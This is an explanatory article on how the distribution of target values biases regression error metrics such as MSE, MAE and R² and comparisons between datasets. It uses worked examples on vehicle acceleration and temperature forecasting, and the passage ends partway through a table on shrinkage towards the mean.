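# How the distribution of target values biases regression error metrics and comparisons between datasets

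## Regression metrics and the target values they are computed on

Regression is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with predicting numbers, such as a house price or tomorrow's temperature. A regression model takes some measurements about a case, its inputs, and outputs one number. The true number for that case is its target value. People usually summarize a regression model's quality as an average error over many cases. This average depends on the target values in the collection as well as on the model, and the effect of the target values can be large enough to change which of two models looks better.

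A training algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the target values in the training data. A flexible model can achieve this partly by memorising those values, which makes its training error a poor guide to its error on new cases. Developers therefore hold back a separate set, the test data, and compute the average error on that.

Suppose a car's computer estimates the car's forward acceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²), from wheel speed, throttle position and similar readings. If the test data come mostly from slow, steady driving, most target values are close to zero and only a few are hard accelerations. The dataset's *target distribution*, meaning how often each target value occurs in it, then has a tall peak at zero and long, thin tails. *A First Step Towards Distribution Invariant Regression Metrics* (Krell and Wehbe, 2020) uses a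 similar example, in which an autonomous vehicle has mostly small accelerations in one recording and more high ones in another.

Real traffic looks much the same. *Microscopic Vehicle Trajectory Datasets from UAV-collected Video for Heterogeneous, Area-Based Urban Traffic* (Ali, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives vehicle accelerations measured thirty times a second from drone video of six stretches of road in and around Delhi. At all six, the distribution peaks around zero, and the rare values in the tails include the conflicts and evasive manoeuvres that matter most to safety researchers. The spread differs from site to site and can be larger in slower traffic. The standard deviation was 0.28 m/s² on a road where traffic averaged 36 km/h and 0.44 m/s² on a congested one where it averaged 11 km/h. *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model* (Liu, Zhao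 and colleagues, 2019) reports that accelerations in everyday driving roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which small values are very common and frequency falls off more slowly towards the large values than in a bell curve.

### Five predictions and five metrics

Suppose the car's model makes these five predictions, four of them during gentle driving and one as the car pulls away hard:

| Case | Target value (m/s²) | Prediction (m/s²) | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
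| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Write $n$ for the number of test cases, $y_i$ for the target value of case $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction. The **mean squared error** (MSE) is the average of the last column:

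$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 = \frac{1.02}{5} = 0.204$$

Its unit is the square of the original unit, which is awkward to read, so many people report the square root instead. This **root mean squared error** (RMSE) is $\sqrt{0.204}\approx 0.45$ m/s². The **mean absolute error** (MAE) skips the squaring:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i| = \frac{1.2}{5} = 0.24 \text{ m/s}^2$$

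Squaring gives large errors extra influence. Case 5 accounts for 83% of the MAE and 98% of the MSE.

The other two metrics have no unit. The coefficient of determination, **R²**, sets the model's squared errors against those of a trivial rival that outputs the test set's average target value, $\bar{y}$, every time. In the table $\bar{y}$ is 0.6, and the rival's squared errors add up to 4.10:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{rival}}} = 1-\frac{1.02}{4.10} \approx 0.75$$

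Here $S_{\text{model}}=\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2$ is the sum of the model's squared errors, and $S_{\text{rival}}=\sum_{i}(\bar{y}-y_i)^2$ is the sum of the rival's.

A perfect model scores 1 and the trivial baseline scores 0. A model that does worse than the baseline scores below 0, with no lower limit.

The **Pearson correlation**, $r$, measures how closely the predictions and the target values follow a rising straight line. With $\bar{\hat{y}}$ for the average prediction, which is 0.4 here:

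$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{2.27}{\sqrt{1.26\times 4.10}} \approx 0.999$$

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, so a model that missed the one hard acceleration by 1 m/s² still gets a nearly perfect score of 0.999. This can happen because correlation measures how closely the predictions, plotted against the targets, follow any rising straight line, not just the line where they are equal. A model that predicted exactly half of every target value would have a correlation of 1.

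Researchers have long favoured squared error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 63 papers summarised forecasts by an average score, of which 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. Businesses tended to use the absolute percentage error, which is the absolute error divided by the target value. This is undefined when the target is zero, as accelerations often are. Even research on rare target values still uses the usual metrics. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (2026) evaluates its method with RMSE, MAE and R², which it describes as standard.

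### The ideal predictor

Even the best possible model makes errors, because the inputs rarely determine the target value completely. Suppose the car's sensors cannot detect the slope of the road. With the same throttle and wheel speed, the car accelerates at 0.8 m/s² on a slight climb and at 1.2 m/s² on a slight descent, and the two are equally common. If the model outputs 1.0, it is off by 0.2 every time, and the MSE is 0.04. If it outputs 1.2, it is right half the time and off by 0.4 the other half, and the MSE doubles to 0.08.

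The best choice under squared error is always the average. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, derives this by splitting the expected squared error into two parts. Let $X$ stand for the inputs, $Y$ for the target value and $f(X)$ for the model's prediction. $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$ means the average over all cases that could occur, and a vertical bar means "given":

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2\big]$$

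The first part is the spread of the target value among cases with identical inputs. It does not involve $f$, so a better model cannot reduce it. The second part is a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when $f(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. The *ideal predictor*, the one with the lowest expected squared error, therefore outputs the mean of the target given the inputs.

Predicting the conditional mean is ideal only for squared error. The best prediction under absolute error is the median, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the mean can score worse than one who ignores the data. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored several forecasters on it. One knew how the simulation worked and predicted the true conditional mean each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but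 a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96).

### What "over-represented" means without classes

Class imbalance can be measured by counting the cases in each class. A set of 950 ordinary emails and 50 spam emails has 19 ordinary emails for each spam email. Acceleration is continuous, so if the measurements are fine enough, hardly any two cases share exactly the same value. We can instead count the cases within an interval of values.

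A histogram divides the range of target values into bins, usually of equal width, and shows the number of cases in each as a bar. Its shape depends on the number of bins, and Krell and Wehbe warn that changing the bins can make the same data look completely different. A density is the smooth counterpart of a histogram. At any target value, it is the share of cases in a very narrow interval around that value, divided by the width of the interval. The area under the density curve between two values is the share of cases between them, so the total area is 1. One common way to estimate a density is to put a small smooth bump on every case and add up the bumps, which requires choosing how wide the bumps should be.

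Suppose that, of 1,000 test cases from the car, 300 have target values between 0 and 0.1 m/s² and 2 have target values between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². The first interval holds 3,000 cases per m/s² of target range and the second holds 4, so the test cases are 750 times as dense in the first interval as in the second. A continuous target value is over-represented in this sense when there are many more test cases per unit of target range around it than elsewhere.

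*Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues, 2024) generalises the definition of balance from classes to continuous targets. If nobody has a reason to care more about one part of the target range than another, a dataset is perfectly balanced when the density of its target values is flat, so intervals of equal length hold equal shares of the cases. The definition needs a finite range, because no distribution can be spread evenly over an infinite line. It also needs a decision about which values matter, because a lack of cases does no harm in a region that nobody cares about.

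In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) measure how unevenly target values are distributed with a single number, the imbalance ratio. It is the density of training cases in the middle half of the distribution (the 25th to the 75th percentile of the target value) divided by the density in the two tails together (the lowest and highest tenths of the cases). Density here is the number of cases divided by the width of the target range they cover. A flat distribution has a ratio of 1. The most even of their nine datasets, on the charge level of a battery, has a ratio of 2.0, while another, Monterey, has a ratio of 41.2. Monterey holds 120,777 training cases from real driving, and the target value is the car's sideways velocity, which reaches extreme values when the tyres are close to losing grip. Since the middle half contains two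 and a half times as many cases as the two tails, a ratio of 41.2 means that the tails cover about sixteen times as much of the velocity range as the middle half.

### Error at a given target value

To find out how a model does in one part of the target range, one can average the errors over the cases whose true value lies there. This is the *conditional error* at a target value $y$. For absolute error, with $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, the formula is

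$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Y-\hat{Y}|\;\big|\;Y=y\,\big]$$

and squared error has a counterpart. A finite test set seldom holds several cases at exactly $y$, so in practice people average over a small range around it, such as one bin of a histogram.

In the five-case table, the conditional error is 0.05 m/s² over the four gentle cases and 1.0 m/s² at the hard acceleration, which is twenty times as large but based on a single case. The MAE over all five cases, 0.24 m/s², does not represent the error in either kind of driving.

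Conditional error groups cases by their true values, regardless of the predictions. Kowatsch and colleagues give the example of a case with a true value of 17 and a prediction of 11, whose error of 6 goes into the bin for 17. Similarly, case 5 counts towards accelerations near 2.4 m/s², even though the model output 1.4. A conditional error above zero does not prove that a better model exists, because conditional error fixes the target value, while the ideal predictor works from the inputs. On the road with the undetected slope, the ideal predictor outputs 1.0 m/s², which is 0.2 too low in every case with a true acceleration of 1.2.

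### Two questions about an average error

Krell and Wehbe describe how a model can have a good average error without being accurate everywhere. At low accelerations, the relation between a vehicle's sensor readings and its motion may be close to a straight line, and a simple linear model may fit it slightly better than a more flexible one. At high accelerations, the relation bends and the linear model fails. If nearly all the test cases are at low accelerations, the linear model can still have the lower MSE. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression*, a 2025 survey, similarly cautions that the MSE can mislead people who care about rare values, because it doesn't account for how much each test case matters.

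Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If the car will meet gentle and hard accelerations in the same proportions as the test set, and errors of the same size matter equally in both, then the plain average is the right measure. Puetz and colleagues likewise consider MAE, MSE and R² suitable for many regression problems. Their objection applies when a model has to be reliable across the whole target range, such as one whose estimates feed a car's stability control.

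An average error depends on the dataset's target values as well as on the model, so averages from different datasets may not be comparable. For example, a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts an acceleration of zero would have an RMSE of 0.31 m/s² at the site with the narrowest spread of accelerations and 0.44 m/s² at the site with the widest, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Ali and colleagues report. Its error is 40% higher at the second site, although the model is equally useless at both. R² is unit-free, but its values may not be comparable between datasets either, because the variance of the target values differs, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. How far a correction can help depends on what differs between the datasets. In covariate shift, the inputs occur with different frequencies,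 but the relation from input to target stays the same. In target shift, the target values occur with different frequencies, but the distribution of inputs for each target value stays the same.

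## How common target values dominate an average error

An average error weights the error in each part of the target range by that part's share of the test cases. An improvement on common target values therefore moves the average more than an equal improvement on rare ones.

### Splitting the average by target range

Divide the target range into $K$ intervals that do not overlap, so that the true value of each test case puts it into exactly one of them. Let $n_k$ be the number of cases in interval $k$ and $e_k$ their mean squared error. The squared errors in that interval add up to $n_k e_k$. Adding these totals over all the intervals and dividing by the number of test cases, $n$, gives the MSE:

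$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k e_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k e_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

In the five-case table, the four gentle cases have a mean squared error of 0.005 and the hard acceleration has a squared error of 1.00. The MSE is $0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 0.204$, as before.

If a developer lowers $e_k$ by one unit and the errors in the other intervals don't change, the MSE falls by $p_k$. The car's 1,000 test cases include 300 between 0 and 0.1 m/s² and 2 between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s², so the same reduction in an interval's mean squared error lowers the overall MSE 150 times as much in the first interval as in the second.

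The MAE splits in the same way, with mean absolute errors in place of $e_k$. The RMSE and R² do not split as simply, but on any one test set they rank models in the same order as the MSE, because taking the square root preserves order and R² compares every model with the same trivial baseline.

Kowatsch and colleagues derive the continuous version. Let $L(y, f(x))$ be the error measure, such as the squared error, for a case with inputs $x$ and target value $y$. The expected error is the average of $L$ over the joint density of inputs and targets, $p(x,y)$. This density equals $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, the density of the inputs at a given target value times the density of the target value itself, so

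$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \int\!\left(\int L(y,f(x))\,p(x\mid y)\,dx\right)p(y)\,dy = \int e(y)\,p(y)\,dy$$

The inner integral, $e(y)$, is the conditional error at $y$, and the target density $p(y)$ replaces the shares $p_k$. For the car, the density is 3 per m/s² between 0 and 0.1 m/s², and 0.004 per m/s² between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². Lowering the conditional squared error by 0.1 over a width of 0.1 m/s² reduces the MSE by 0.03 in the first interval and by 0.00004 in the second.

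A model with the lower error in every interval also has the lower average error, whatever the target distribution. The share of examples in each interval can therefore change which model has the lower average only if each model has the lower error in at least one interval.

### Two models and a changing share of rare cases

Suppose two models forecast the temperature at noon tomorrow. Most days are ordinary and a few are very hot. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model makes errors of a single size on each kind of day:

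| Model | Error, ordinary days | Error, hot days | Squared error, ordinary days | Squared error, hot days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 °C | 5 °C | 1 | 25 |
| B | 1.58 °C | 2 °C | 2.5 | 4 |

Model A is somewhat better on ordinary days and much worse on hot ones. If 5% of the test days are hot, A has the lower MSE:

$$\text{MSE}_A = 0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times 25 = 2.20$$
$$\text{MSE}_B = 0.95\times 2.5 + 0.05\times 4 = 2.575$$

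Weighting the two kinds of day equally reverses the result, even though each model's error on each kind of day stays the same. The average error is then 13 for A and 3.25 for B.

If $q$ is the share of hot days, the MSE of A is $1+24q$ and that of B is $2.5+1.5q$. The two are equal when $22.5q = 1.5$, so $q = 1/15$, or about 6.7%. In a test set of 1,000 days, A has the lower MSE with 50 hot days and B has the lower MSE with 67, so replacing 17 ordinary days with hot ones reverses their ranking.

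Krell and Wehbe's linear model of vehicle motion behaves like model A. It is slightly better at common accelerations but fails at rare ones. Puetz and colleagues showed the same effect with four artificial models whose error depended only on the true value. One was accurate in the middle of the target range and poor in the tails, and another was accurate only in the tails. The other two had nearly even errors across the range, low for one and mediocre for the other. The test set was evenly spread over the range at first, and they gradually changed it until 95% of the cases came from a peaked distribution. As the test set changed, the four models ranked in two different orders by MSE and three by MAE. This happened with each of the three peaked distributions they tried.

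### Rare cases can still supply most of the total

*Local distribution-based adaptive oversampling for imbalanced regression* (2025) warns that errors in densely populated regions can dominate the RMSE. Ribeiro and Moniz write in *Imbalanced regression and extreme value prediction* (2020) that standard metrics focus on the most common values. Krell and Wehbe write that if a model is perfect in one crowded bin and far off elsewhere, the usual measures "would basically ignore the other bins".

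Common cases do not always contribute most of an average error. When 5% of days are hot, model A's MSE of 2.20 consists of 0.95 from ordinary days and 1.25, or 57%, from hot days. Rare cases contribute more than half of the MSE whenever the ratio of their average squared error to that of common cases exceeds the ratio of common to rare cases. Here there are 19 ordinary days for every hot day, and model A's average squared error is 25 times as large on hot days. For model B, whose errors are more even, hot days contribute only 8%.

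Krell and Wehbe consider the extreme case, in which the model is perfect in the crowded bin and the whole MSE comes from the other bins. The MSE can still be small. For example, a squared error of 25 on 1% of the cases and zero on the rest gives an MSE of 0.25, which looks good to anyone who doesn't know how the errors are distributed.

Real data also provide evidence of this. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Californian house prices in which a model did reasonably well on typical houses but had much larger penalties on the most expensive ones. In a second dataset, on electricity consumption, brief spikes in demand inflated the RMSE, especially in one test split. Hydrologists have the same difficulty when they compare simulated with measured river flow. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* attributes it to the heavy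 tails of the squared errors, which let a few data points strongly influence a score.

Some researchers object that squared error gives rare events too much weight. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this argument about programs that learn to act by trial and error, using a regression model to estimate how well things will turn out. It proves that in some problems the MAE is as small as $1/n$ while the RMSE is at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. A model can produce such a gap by being exactly right except in one case out of 10,000, where it is off by 1. Its MAE is then 0.0001 and its RMSE is 0.01, a hundred times as large. The paper argues that good decisions depend mainly on the probable states, so the RMSE overstates the error that matters.

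Both complaints are compatible with the decomposition, because a group contributes $p_k e_k$ to the average error, while reducing the group's error by one unit lowers the average by $p_k$. Ribeiro and Moniz make a stronger argument when they explain that reducing the error on common values has a considerable impact on the average. With 5% hot days, cutting the mean squared error on ordinary days by one unit lowers the overall MSE by 0.95, while the same cut on hot days lowers it by 0.05. Predicting every ordinary day exactly would lower model A's MSE by 0.95. To gain as much from hot days, a developer would have to reduce the squared error there from 25 to 6, which means cutting the error from 5 °C to about 2.4 °C.

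Improving predictions for hot days may still be easier. If model A is already as accurate on ordinary days as its inputs allow, developers can lower the MSE only by improving it on hot days. Developers have less reason to work on rare values under an average error when they can also make progress on common ones, or when improving accuracy on one group reduces accuracy on the other.

### The same comparison with absolute errors

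Large errors on rare cases count for less in the MAE than in the MSE. Model A's MAE is $1+4q$ and model B's is about $1.58+0.42q$. These are equal when $q$ is about 16%, whereas the two models' MSEs are equal when $q$ is 6.7%.

| Share of hot days | MSE of A | MSE of B | MAE of A (°C) | MAE of B (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | **2.20** | 2.575 | **1.20** | 1.60 |
| 10% | 3.40 | **2.65** | **1.40** | 1.62 |
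| 20% | 5.80 | **2.80** | 1.80 | **1.66** |
| 50% | 13.00 | **3.25** | 3.00 | **1.79** |

Bold marks the better score in each pair. When hot days make up between 6.7% and 16% of the data, MAE and MSE disagree about which model is better, even though the predictions are the same. When 5% of days are hot, those days account for 21% of model A's MAE and 57% of its MSE.

Squaring also changes how much a small improvement counts. Suppose again that 5% of days are hot, and that a developer reduces model A's error by 0.1 °C on either ordinary days or hot days. The MAE falls by 0.095 if the improvement is on ordinary days and by 0.005 if it is on hot days, a ratio of 19 to 1. The MSE falls by 0.18 and 0.05, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, because taking 0.1 °C off a large error reduces its square by more than taking it off a small one. This partly offsets the rarity of hot days. Replacing the MSE with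 the MAE, which people sometimes do to make a score less sensitive to outliers, therefore gives common values more influence.

Rare large errors still contribute to the MAE. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed an example with two models and 100 test cases. The first model is off by 2 on every case, and the second is off by 0.5 on 95 cases and by 30 on the other five. The second model has a slightly lower MAE, 1.975 against 2.000, even though its five large errors make up 76% of that figure. Its RMSE is more than three times as high, 6.726 against 2.000. Baygin and colleagues recommend the RMSE when large errors are harmful and the MAE for describing a typical error, and they advise reporting both with a plot of the errors.

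Statisticians have a different reason for choosing between MSE and MAE. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the debate back more than two centuries and argues that the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the observed data are most probable under the model with the lowest MSE. The same is true of the model with the lowest MAE if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. In 1920 Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was optimal for bell-shaped errors, but he let Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

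This argument does not settle how much rare target values should count. It assumes that errors are independent and have the same distribution in every case, but model A's errors are five times as large on hot days. Hodson notes that models of river flow usually violate the assumption too. Allowing for unequal spread within the same theory would reduce the weight of the hot days. For bell-shaped errors whose spread varies, the most probable model minimises the sum of squared errors, each divided by its variance, so a noisy part of the target range counts for less per unit of squared error. That weighting is sensible for extracting as much information as possible from noisy data, but a fire service has the different goal of getting good forecasts for hot days.

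### When the ordinary average is the right one

As in the car example, weighting by frequency is correct if two conditions hold: target values are as frequent in the test set as in use, and the cost of an error is proportional to the error measure. Suppose each unit of error costs $c$, whatever the target value. The expected cost per case is then

$$\sum_{k} p_k^{\text{use}}\,c\,e_k = c\sum_{k} p_k e_k \quad\text{if}\quad p_k^{\text{use}} = p_k$$

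where $p_k^{\text{use}}$ is the share of cases in interval $k$ when the model is in use. The sum on the right is the ordinary average error, so the model with the lower average is the cheaper one to use.

For example, suppose an electricity company buys power according to the forecast, and each degree of error costs it €1,000 on any day of the year. If 5% of days are hot, model A's errors cost €1,200 a day on average and model B's about €1,600. On hot days, A's errors cost €5,000 and B's €2,000, but hot days are too rare to outweigh A's smaller errors on ordinary days. Giving hot and ordinary days equal weight would make B look better, with an average error of 1.79 °C against 3.00 °C, but a company that chose B for this reason would pay about €400 a day more than with A.

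Kowatsch and colleagues define balance in terms of which values matter. They point out that if a value's relevance is just its frequency, every dataset is balanced. Calling a dataset imbalanced therefore assumes that some values matter more than their frequency suggests. Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a forecast should specify the error measure in advance, or state which quantity, such as the mean, they want the forecaster to predict. Otherwise the forecaster has to guess which errors matter.

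The first condition fails when the test data come from different circumstances than the model's intended use. If the test days come from cool years with 5% hot days and the model will be used in a climate with 10%, A has the lower MSE on the test set, but B will have the lower MSE in use. Replacing the test shares with the expected ones corrects this as long as the errors within each range stay the same. Krell and Wehbe borrow this idea from importance sampling, which uses weights to make a sample from one distribution represent another. Each case gets a weight equal to the desired density at its target value divided by the density there in the test data. The desired density can be the one expected in the application. Giving every part of the range equal weight is right only if the application calls for a flat density.

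Even a random sample from the right population can contain too many or too few hot days. In a test set of 200 days drawn at random from a climate with 5% hot days, at least 14 days (7%) will be hot about 13% of the time. A 7% share is above the threshold of 1/15, so B would have the lower MSE in those samples even though A has the lower expected squared error. The ordinary average is unbiased over many test sets, but it can be misleading in a single small one.

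The second condition fails when errors of the same size have different consequences. Ribeiro and Moniz give the example of a 30 °C forecast during the wildfire season. The error is 10 °C whether the true temperature is 20 °C or 40 °C, but it is more hazardous at 40 °C. Giving high temperatures more weight can then make the score reflect the actual harm better. The consequences can also grow faster or slower than the error measure. With 10% hot days, the electricity company should still choose A because its costs are proportional to the absolute error, but if they grew with the square of the error, it should choose B.

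Weighting errors by target value is sometimes not enough. Ribeiro and Moniz also discuss forecasts of nitrogen dioxide in Oslo's air, where they treat concentrations above 150 micrograms per cubic metre as dangerous. For a true value of 151, they compare predictions of 149 and 200. They argue against replacing the numbers with two classes, "safe" and "dangerous", because this would make the much less accurate prediction look better. But if the forecast is used only to decide whether to warn the public, the prediction of 149 leads to the wrong decision with an error of 2, while the prediction of 200 leads to the right one with an error of 49. Weighting by target value can't change which prediction scores better, because both have the same true value and so receive the same weight.

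## Why models do worse on rare values and how much the average hides

Most models are more accurate in some parts of the target range than in others, and an average error hides this. They usually do worse on rare values, for some combination of four reasons. First, training minimises an error that weights target values by frequency, just as the test metric does. Second, the training data contains few examples of rare values. Third, extreme values often occur in conditions where measurements are noisier or the relation from inputs to target is more complicated. Fourth, whenever the inputs don't fully determine the target, predictions shrink towards the mean, even those of an ideal predictor.

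### Frequency weights in the training loss

Training lowers a *loss*, which in regression is usually the MSE or MAE over the training cases, so common target values count for more in the loss, just as they do in the test error. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Kowatsch and colleagues argue that gradient descent therefore fits the model mainly to the dense parts of the target range.

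The weights matter when better predictions for one group mean worse predictions for another, as when a straight line has to approximate a curve, or when training stops before the model has fitted the rare cases. They make no difference to a model that fits every case exactly, because its loss is lowest when every error is zero.

In 2024, Kowatsch and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose target values clustered around 0 and around 1. They trained a small neural network to minimise the MAE and varied how many cases near 0 there were for each case near 1. The test data had the same proportions as the training data, and each figure is an average over ten runs:

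| Cases near 0 per case near 1 | Overall MAE | MAE near 0 | MAE near 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The overall MAE halved while the error on the rare group rose tenfold. With 20 cases near 0 for every case near 1, a model that always predicted 0 would have an MAE of about 1/21, or 0.048, so the network was hardly better. A shortage of rare cases cannot explain the larger error on that group, because the experimenters kept the number of cases near 1 constant and only added cases near 0.

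Some of the decline may be correct behaviour. If certain inputs occur in both groups, adding cases near 0 makes 0 the better guess for those inputs. The groups seem to overlap, since a similar network that only classified cases by group was wrong 6% of the time even when the groups were equally large. If they overlap like two equal bell curves, the best possible predictor at a ratio of 20 to 1 would assign about 28% of the rare cases to the wrong group, giving an MAE near 0.28 on that group. The network's MAE of 0.90 is much higher, so overlap probably explains only a minor part of the decline.

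Comparisons of different losses on the same data support the same conclusion. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026) compares five losses for predicting the remaining time of a business process. On rare values, the ordinary unweighted loss had the worst average rank, 4.50, while a loss that gives extreme values more weight came first every time. Even so, errors on the rarest durations sometimes exceeded those of a model that always predicts the median. A model can also improve its rank on rare values by exaggerating its predictions, so a better rank is weaker evidence than it seems.

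Puetz and colleagues report results for the same type of network trained with absolute error and with squared error, which puts more weight on large errors. When they weighted all parts of the target range equally, the version trained with squared error had the lower test error on seven of their nine sensor tasks. On Monterey, the task of estimating a car's sideways velocity, this test error was 0.16 with squared error and 0.44 with absolute error, although the results with absolute error varied widely between training runs.

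### Few examples to learn from

Suppose the car's acceleration varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² among cases with identical inputs. A model trained on 300 such cases can estimate their mean to within about $0.2/\sqrt{300}\approx 0.01$ m/s². With two cases, the typical error is $0.2/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.14$ m/s². Real models do better on rare inputs because they also learn from similar cases, but this depends on the relation between inputs and acceleration being much the same in common and rare conditions.

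Scarcity is different from imbalance. If the car's developers collected ten million cases in the same proportions as the original thousand, they would have 20,000 between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² instead of two. The dataset would be just as imbalanced, but scarcity would no longer be much of a problem.

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the absolute number of rare examples matters, though it comes from classifying cell types rather than from regression. On two datasets that were about equally imbalanced, the paper compared the standard loss with several designed for rare classes. The best of these improved the average score by 9.9% on the dataset whose rare types had fewer examples, and by 0.9% on the other. Across 19 rare cell types, those with fewer training examples tended to gain more (the correlation between the gain and the logarithm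 of the number of examples was −0.77). The correlation excludes four types on which every loss did badly, so a better loss seems to help with scarce examples only up to a point.

Scarcity also makes training less steady. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches, and Moukpe, Chan and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications*, point out that many batches may contain no rare cases. If a share $\pi$ of the training cases are rare, a batch of $B$ cases has none with probability $(1-\pi)^B$. With one rare case per thousand and batches of 32, the probability is 97%. Over many batches, rare cases still influence training in proportion to their number, but that influence is concentrated in a few updates. Moukpe and colleagues therefore construct each batch to include rare cases.

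Researchers tested several methods on five datasets with very uneven target distributions. When the target range was divided into equal intervals, the fullest interval held at least 1,000 times as many cases as the emptiest. One method, DenseLoss, gives rare training cases more weight. In forecasts of the peak intensity of proton storms from the Sun, its MAE was 0.24 overall and 2.25 on rare cases, more than nine times as high. In predictions of the forces in a robot arm, its MAE was 0.058 overall and 0.076 on rare cases. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on rare cases can therefore be large or small when imbalance is extreme.

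Weighting also can't supply cases that nobody has observed. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) makes this point about fast models that stand in for slow calculations of whether a slope will collapse. Each new training case requires another slow calculation. As the title indicates, spreading a fixed number of these calculations more evenly over the possible results moved the accuracy to a different part of the range without improving it overall.

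### Noise and complexity at the extremes

Rare conditions can be intrinsically harder to predict because the relation being modeled is more complex. For Krell and Wehbe's vehicle, the relation between sensor readings and motion is nearly linear only at low accelerations. Measurements can also become less reliable. Puetz and colleagues note that sensors may saturate under extreme conditions, and that the permitted error of standard thermocouples, a common temperature sensor, grows with temperature.

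To estimate the noise in their nine tasks, they found the 20 cases with the most similar inputs to each training case. They then divided the variance of those 20 target values by the variance of all target values in the dataset. A ratio near 0 means that cases with similar inputs nearly always have similar target values. At 1, the target values of similar cases differ as much as those of cases picked at random, and above 1 they differ even more.

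On Monterey, the ratio was about 0.05 in the middle of the target range and above 1 in both tails, where the tyres are close to losing grip. On PM10, where the task is to estimate the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across in Beijing's air, the ratio rose from about 0.1 at low concentrations to more than 3.5 at the highest. The battery-charge task had almost no noise, with a ratio below 0.02 everywhere. In the heart-rate and tyre-temperature tasks, the ratio varied less across the target range.

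These ratios probably overstate the noise in the tails. Where cases are sparse, a case's 20 nearest neighbors are less similar to it, so their target values would differ more even if the inputs determined the target exactly. If the noise is real, however, giving rare cases more weight in training also gives more weight to their random deviations. Puetz and colleagues conclude that correcting for imbalance is most likely to amplify noise on the tasks that most need the correction. On the battery task, by contrast, they would attribute any error in the tails to the model's limits.

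### Shrinkage towards the mean

Even with unlimited data, equal noise everywhere and a perfect model, errors can be larger at extreme values. Suppose the target $Y$ follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. It is the sum of a part $M$ that the inputs determine and an independent part $U$ that they don't:

$$Y = M + U, \qquad \text{Var}(M) = 1-s, \qquad \text{Var}(U) = s$$

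Both parts are Gaussian with mean 0, and $s$ is the share of the variance that nobody can predict from the inputs. The ideal predictor outputs $M$, so its error is $U$ and its MSE is $s$.

Now consider only the cases whose true value is $y$. The covariance of $M$ and $Y$ is $1-s$, because $U$ is independent of $M$, and the variance of $Y$ is 1. For Gaussian variables, the mean of $M$ among these cases is the covariance divided by the variance of $Y$, times $y$:

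$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid Y=y] = (1-s)\,y$$

The variance of $M$ among them is $(1-s)-(1-s)^2 = s(1-s)$. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the same mean and variance. The ideal prediction is therefore too close to zero by $sy$ on average and varies around that average with variance $s(1-s)$. Adding the square of the average error to the variance gives the conditional squared error:

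$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-Y)^2\mid Y=y\big] = s^2y^2 + s(1-s)$$

If the inputs leave 20% of the variance unexplained, this is 0.16 at the mean and 0.52 at three standard deviations from it, while the overall MSE is 0.20. The gap widens as the target becomes harder to predict:

| Unpredictable share $s$ | Overall MSE | At $y=0$ | At $y=1$ | At $y=2$ | At $y=3$ |
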